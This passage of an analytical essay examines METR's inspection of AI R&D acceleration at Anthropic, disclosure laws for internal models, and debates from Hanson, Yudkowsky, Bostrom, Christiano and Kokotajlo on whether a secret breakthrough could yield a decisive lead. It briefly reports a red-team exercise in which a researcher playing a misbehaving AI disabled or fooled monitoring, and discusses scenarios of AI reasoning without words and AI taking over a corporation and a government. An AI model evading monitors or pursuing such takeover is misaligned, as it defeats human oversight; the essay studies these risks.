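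McCandlish's statement is the clearest yet from a leading lab that its unpublished methods are worth a great deal. It is hard to reconcile with Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explained most of the differences at the frontier up to 2025, though both could be right if methods began to matter more in 2026. But McCandlish gave only an upper limit for most models, with no figures for individual ones, and a company that has just sold shares to the public benefits from looking efficient. Training runs are also only part of the cost. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

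### METR's inspection of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had more access to a leading lab's research than any earlier outside evaluator is known to have had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so its staff relied on Anthropic's records of what those models could do.

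Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Much of the evidence comes from the AECI, which since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

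METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this acceleration by increasing training compute faster than before, which agrees with what McCandlish disclosed a month later. METR judged that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October, roughly 80 per cent by a subjective estimate. Other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. AI was mainly helping human researchers, though there were early signs of it working more independently.

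The interviews are harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. But a quickly written experiment still has to wait for chips, and many ideas fail. Staff could therefore be 12 times as productive at their desks while the models improve only twice as fast.

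Someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a one-time jump at Mythos could explain these models, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports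 that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have worked this out, and METR published its view nearly four months after mid-July.

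METR could state its conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

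Both of his reasons are credible, and OpenAI gave the same two for withholding GPT-4's design in 2023. They also suggest that there was something worth hiding, since a list of ordinary methods would help nobody. Still, Anthropic may have withheld more than it needed to. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, suspected in November that the redacted material included loss figures like OpenAI's, and argued that they couldn't be very sensitive if OpenAI had just published its own. Anthropic released its loss curve within a month of the METR report.

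An inspector the public trusts can confirm that a lab is making fast progress without revealing its method. METR, which does such inspections, is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, though they give it free use of their models. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

### What the law requires on internal models

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a company to tell the public how its training methods work. A few rules apply to models that a company uses only internally, and European officials can ask companies about the design of their models.

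California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest on internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. It also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It doesn't require companies to describe their algorithms, and they may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the nature of the redactions.

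California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A secret method that reduces the compute needed for training can keep a model below this threshold. With a compute-equivalent gain of 10, for example, a lab could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would otherwise have taken 5 × 10²⁶. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this is already happening, although California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and he may not have included them. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵.

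The EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document its architecture, parameter count, main design choices and training methods, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, includes a standard form for it. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, and the public gets much less, such as a summary of the training data. These duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, so a lab that used a model only for its own research would largely escape them.

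The American federal government relies on a voluntary framework. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a June 2026 executive order asked developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The analysis argues that this works like licensing in practice. The 30-day window doesn't apply to models that a lab never plans to release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework operates, so outsiders can't tell whether officials ask about methods.

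Members of Congress have made three larger proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might well come across a secret method, as METR's staff probably did, but they could describe it to anyone else only with the company's permission or under a legal duty to disclose it.

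Financial law has already led Anthropic to disclose one fact about its internal work. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company said it had delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Amodei gave a fuller public account on 30 November and put the delay at six weeks or more. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making models more capable, and asked Congress to make every leading lab wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

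Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. There is some precedent. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Evaluators with that kind of access could test an unreleased model themselves, which METR did not do in its autumn inspection, and could notice a jump in capability within days. Whether the public heard about it would depend on what the company allowed them to publish.

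## Whether a hidden breakthrough could give a decisive lead

Several theorists have argued that a secret that puts a company a few months ahead could matter far more in AI than in most industries, where it wins some extra customers. Their reason is that an AI lab can use a better model to help build the next one. They began arguing about this in 2008, when no language model could reliably write a coherent paragraph, and later events have tested some of their assumptions.

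### A few great insights or thousands of small ones

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, opened the argument with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its staff make tools that help them make better tools, and it keeps the main improvements to itself. It plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. The blog posts that followed make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

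Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued that a breakthrough could give an AI project a decisive lead, because the design of a mind matters much more than the number of minds. A chimpanzee shares about 95 per cent of its DNA with a human and has a quarter of the brain volume, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. If a few changes to a brain can make that much difference, a project that finds the right changes to an AI could overtake rivals with many more staff.

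Yudkowsky also expected the improvements to stay inside the project. In 2008 nearly every ambitious AI project had its own architecture, and programmers could rarely transfer what one program had learned to another. An improvement to one AI would therefore be of little use to people working on competing projects, even if they heard about it.

Hanson replied with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to an audience. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later, and his team dispersed without having become radically more productive. Hanson doubted that the outcome would have changed much even if Engelbart had travelled to the future and seen modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small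 insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together make it about a million times more effective. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world, and he saw no evidence that such insights come in quick succession. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

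The transformer is a strong counterexample to that last remark, since even in small experiments an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to match a modern transformer. But the transformer also undermines Yudkowsky's reason for expecting improvements to stay with the lab that found them. Nearly every lab now builds on the same basic architecture, so a method that works for one has a good chance of working for the others. Upstage, for instance, adopted Moonshot's new attention layer within nine months.

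Hanson had pointed out another difficulty ten years earlier, in a mailing-list message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted. He argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson meant this as evidence that small insights matter, but it also means that big insights, the most valuable secrets, are the easiest to steal. Thousands of small improvements are harder to steal, but a single lab is less likely to find them all.

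In 2008, Hanson listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. He attributed the smaller gaps of the farming and industrial eras mainly to information leaking more easily. If he is right, leads should lengthen as labs stop publishing, so his argument now supports Yudkowsky's position more than it did in 2008.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The best-known account of a decisive lead is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. KatjaGrace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7* that, in Bostrom's terms, a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other advantages are enough for complete world domination. The project could then form a singleton, a single agency able to solve all major global coordination problems. A company can sell the best model for years without coming close to this standard.

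In past technological races, the leading project was often a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom thought a lead no longer than that could matter far more if progress were very fast. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, six months apart. The leader's system is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The second project may have begun its own rapid rise and still be too far behind to catch up when the first one finishes.

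Bostrom thought such a project might also be quite small. If most of the necessary insights were public, a small team could add the missing ones and combine them all, as eight Google researchers did with the transformer. A group that kept its work secret would then benefit from what everyone else published.

In a reply for Katja Grace's reading group on the book, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because an inventor earns more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. He added that a small group with better technology would still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighed the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

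A reader called diegocaleiro objected that a project could dominate without producing half the world's output, since it might only need to overpower the main armies or be good at stealing. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But the required gain depends on the starting budget. A company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold productivity gain to match Christiano's billion-dollar team after its 10,000-fold gain.

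### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from useful to vastly more capable than people. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it would probably be gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. With AI, that version would already be transforming the economy and military power. Christiano therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

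If he is right, a secret method would give a lab a smaller advantage, because when one lab reaches a new level of ability, its rivals will already have models that are almost as good and almost as valuable. Governments and companies will also have had several years to adapt to weaker systems.

Yudkowsky's best answer is that some systems have thresholds, where a small change can have a very large effect. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is slightly smaller than the last, but it can run away if each is slightly larger. Yudkowsky notes that in the worst case an excess of 0.06 per cent can double the output in a tenth of a second. His evidence that intelligence has such a threshold is mainly the difference between chimpanzees and humans, and in *Hard Takeoff* he calls this only a light suggestion.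 Evolution had several million years to accumulate small changes, so the human brain may not depend on any single final one.

Christiano's view is also compatible with very rapid change. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI progresses continuously but takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. In the model, AI far more capable than humans follows within another year. If the share of jobs AI could do rose steadily over the three years, a lab with a one-year lead would be able to automate every job when its nearest rival could automate about 73 per cent. The leader would have a large commercial advantage, but the rival would still have very capable AI.

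### What a hoard of secret ideas is worth

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could win even if Christiano was right to predict something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that during the real Industrial Revolution and the century after it, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them, because new warships and later aircraft could destroy whole fleets of older ones. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough.

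To show how a lab might get that far ahead, Kokotajlo imagined several projects that each make discoveries and choose whether to share them. Each project can use all the public discoveries plus its own private ones, so the one with the most private discoveries has the most to work with, even though its rivals together discover more. He expected the leading labs to "go quiet" at some point and live on investors' money. Theft might not help rivals quickly enough. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project in such a world would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

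Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a lab is hoarding 60 ideas and its rivals find 20 a month, it is three months ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rivals find 200 a month, and the same 60 ideas put the lab only nine days ahead. The lab has to add to its hoard ten times as quickly to keep a three-month lead.

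He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leading lab gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, that research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much shorter.

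Open publication helps trailing labs catch up. If all the leading labs keep their ideas secret, a lab that is three months ahead can stay three months ahead. Secrecy keeps the gap from closing but doesn't by itself lengthen it, while faster progress makes each month of the lead more valuable.

### Turning a secret gain into time

A rival without a secret method can still match the holder's model by using more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. A rival on that trend can make up for a compute-equivalent gain of G after

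waiting time = ln G / ln 4.1 years

For a threefold gain this is 1.10/1.41, or about 0.8 years, and for a tenfold gain it is 2.30/1.41, or about 1.6 years. The holder's compute is growing too, so the rival stays this far behind for as long as it lacks the method. The waiting time is shorter if rivals make discoveries that the holder doesn't have.

The next table shows how long rivals would need to match the model that the holder has at a given moment, under different assumptions.

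| Assumption | Threefold gain | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal compute, and the secret holds | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Rivals rediscover the method after six months | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| The gain grows with scale, measured after three years of secrecy | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| The holder has a third of its rivals' compute | none | 0.9 years |
| Everyone's compute only doubles each year | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |

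If rivals rediscover a method after six months, the size of the gain doesn't affect how long they are behind. They start using the method at the same time whether the gain is threefold or tenfold, though they then need some months to train a model with it. Size matters more if the secret lasts longer. If a method stayed exclusive for 18 months, as OpenAI's reasoning method did, rivals could make up for a threefold gain with more compute after about 10 months, before they had found the method. A tenfold gain would keep them behind for the full 18 months.

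The third row is based on the assumption that the gain rises with the fourth root of the holder's compute. Compute grows 4.1-fold in a year, so the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.25, or 1.42, and the lead lengthens by three months. For the move from LSTMs to transformers, the gain grew roughly with the cube root of compute, which would add four months to the lead each year. This kind of advance is the most dangerous to fall behind on, because a rival that relies on compute alone drops further back even if it expands steadily.

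Having less compute than rivals reduces the lead proportionally. If the holder has a third of its rivals' compute, a tenfold gain leaves only a 3.3-fold advantage. If it has a tenth, the advantage disappears. A small company with such a secret might therefore only match the largest labs, and it would have to keep the secret while raising money for chips. A lab that already had the most compute would add the whole gain to its existing lead.

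### Using the advance to find the next one

These figures treat the secret as a single gain. UberTool's plan was more ambitious, because each improvement would help its staff find the next.

Suppose the field's methods ordinarily improve threefold a year, and the secret also makes the holder's research twice as fast as its rivals'. Faster research alone gives the holder an extra factor of 3^0.5, or 1.7, over six months and 3^1.5, or 5.2, over 18 months. If the original method then leaks, rivals get that method but not the improvements it led to. At the 4.1-fold growth rate, they would still be about 5 months behind if the leak came after six months, and 14 months behind if it came after 18. If the holder's research were three times as fast as theirs, the remaining lead after 18 months would be 28 months.

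A twofold speedup in research is no longer far-fetched, since METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But that finding compares Anthropic with its own past, and its lead depends on how much faster it works than OpenAI or Google, which also use AI in their research. If every lab's research doubles in speed, Anthropic gains no extra lead.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to investing. Someone who owns a bond and spends the interest receives the same payment every year, so the total grows in a straight line, y = mt. Someone who reinvests the interest has a return that depends on the sum already accumulated:

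dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

He thought a self-improving AI would either stall or improve too fast for humans to follow. Smooth improvement at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them.

A modest change in how much AI helps with AI research could have a very large effect on total progress. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the total approaches twice the first improvement. If each leads to another 90 per cent as large, the total approaches ten times the first. If each leads to another at least as large, the total grows without limit.

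Hanson was unconvinced, because growth usually has many causes that reinforce one another and is still steadily exponential. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. He compared such forecasts to the business plans of dot-com companies, which predicted a slow start and then a sudden explosion of sales. It is always possible to write equations that produce an explosion, but very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected more simply that m can have any value. If m is 0.1 a year, y doubles in about seven years, but if m is 10, y doubles in 25 days, and the equation alone isn't enough to predict which will happen.

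### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most detailed story about compounding is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published with three colleagues in April 2025. In it, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI agents to speed up work on the next and keeps its best models for its own research. One of its breakthroughs lets the models reason without writing words. Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027, but OpenBrain's later models soon surpass the stolen one. By the autumn, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AIs doing research. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they don't have enough compute for their experiments.

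The team has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

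A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), judges that events have moved about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. It also corrects the underlying model to account for a lab having to train an AI system before it can benefit from a new method, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. If each training run takes three months, a lab can complete only six in a row during 18 months of secrecy, however quickly its AI researchers produce ideas. The correction weakens the case for sudden dominance more than the case for a lead of a year or so.

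In his essay on perplexity for OpenAI, Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the scenario's breakthroughs, is conceivable as soon as 2027. He bases this on the sudden run of results that OpenAI's models produced in mathematics. He also points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, so a capable model might find many of them quickly.

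A rapid series of discoveries would be easier to keep secret than a single one. A departing engineer can remember one idea, but probably not 50 ideas and the settings that make them work. However, other labs with models of similar ability might make the same discoveries a few months later.

### Waiting for experiments

Pachocki concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, but a lab has to train a large model to find out whether a training method works in one.

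Suppose 55 per cent of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other 45 per cent goes to waiting for experiments. The project then takes 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half its former time. Even if AI reduced the time for the first part to zero, the whole project would be only 2.2 times as fast. The shares are invented, but they show how, with such a bottleneck, Anthropic's staff could feel 12 times as productive while the company's models improved about twice as fast.

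*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports a stronger version of the objection. If the most valuable methods yield large gains only at large scale, a lab can't get their full benefit without continually adding compute. A million AI researchers with no additional chips might then find many ideas that save a few per cent and never learn which of them would matter in a model 100 times as large. A commenter on the retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* makes a similar point about the 2008 debate, arguing that Yudkowsky greatly overrated hard thinking compared with getting more resources. The commenter adds that even by the estimates most favourable to Yudkowsky, compute accounts for about half of progress.

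A secret method that gives the same results with a tenth of the compute also reduces the compute needed to train test models, so the lab that holds it can run about ten times as many experiments on the same chips. AI systems working as engineers can also find faster ways to do the same calculations, which takes little testing at scale, and can stop failing experiments early. But AI systems that do research also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

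The compute bottleneck therefore makes it harder for one breakthrough to lead to others, but not impossible. A large lab with spare compute could use a secret breakthrough to find more, while a small lab would soon be waiting for its experiments to finish.

### Delay, surprise and dominance

A hidden breakthrough could delay competitors, catch the public unprepared, or make one lab permanently dominant, and each outcome depends on different conditions.

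| Premise | Delay for rivals | Surprise for governments and the public | Lasting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't copy or rediscover the method soon | needed | not needed | needed, unless the lab keeps finding new methods |
| The gain outweighs any shortage of compute | needed | not needed | needed |
| Outsiders don't know what the best model can do | not needed | needed | needed if they would otherwise step in |
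| The holder's research speeds up more than its rivals' | not needed | not needed | needed, unless the first gain is overwhelming |
| The lab can turn better AI into power over others | not needed | not needed | needed |

Delaying rivals is the easiest thing for secrecy to achieve, and OpenAI has already done so with its reasoning method. But rivals caught up before the method gave the company anything close to dominance.

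The public could be surprised even if no lab has a secret method. Five labs could all know how to build a model that breaks into most computer systems, and the public would still be unprepared if none of them had said so. This could happen even in Christiano's gradual takeoff, which is often taken to rule it out. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a gradual takeoff would leave time to test AI just below human level and to involve governments, while a sudden one would give little warning. But governments can respond only to what they can see. If a lab's models improve by two points a month and it reveals nothing for a year, outsiders will see that steady progress as a sudden jump of 24 points.

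Lasting dominance requires much more than a technical breakthrough, and the hardest part may come afterwards. In 2008 Hanson warned that if people thought a plan to take over the world with AI could succeed, most of them would treat it as an act of war, even if its makers promised the AI would be kind. Bostrom expected powerful states to watch such projects and perhaps take control of them, although small secret ones might escape notice. In his exchange with diegocaleiro, Christiano thought a dominant firm was far more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with seizing other people's. A company aiming for dominance would therefore have to surprise its own government as well as its competitors while using enormous data centres that anyone can find.

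Kokotajlo answers this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He imagines a corporation that, rather than fighting the United States, gains control of its government through lobbying and activism with the help of its AI, probably after the AI has taken over the corporation. This isn't absurd, since small groups have captured large states before. But it requires an AI that is extraordinarily good at politics, and a secret training method that makes models better at code and mathematics may not produce one. If the government worked with the leading lab, the lab wouldn't have to overcome it, but rival states that learned of the project would still have reason to stop it.
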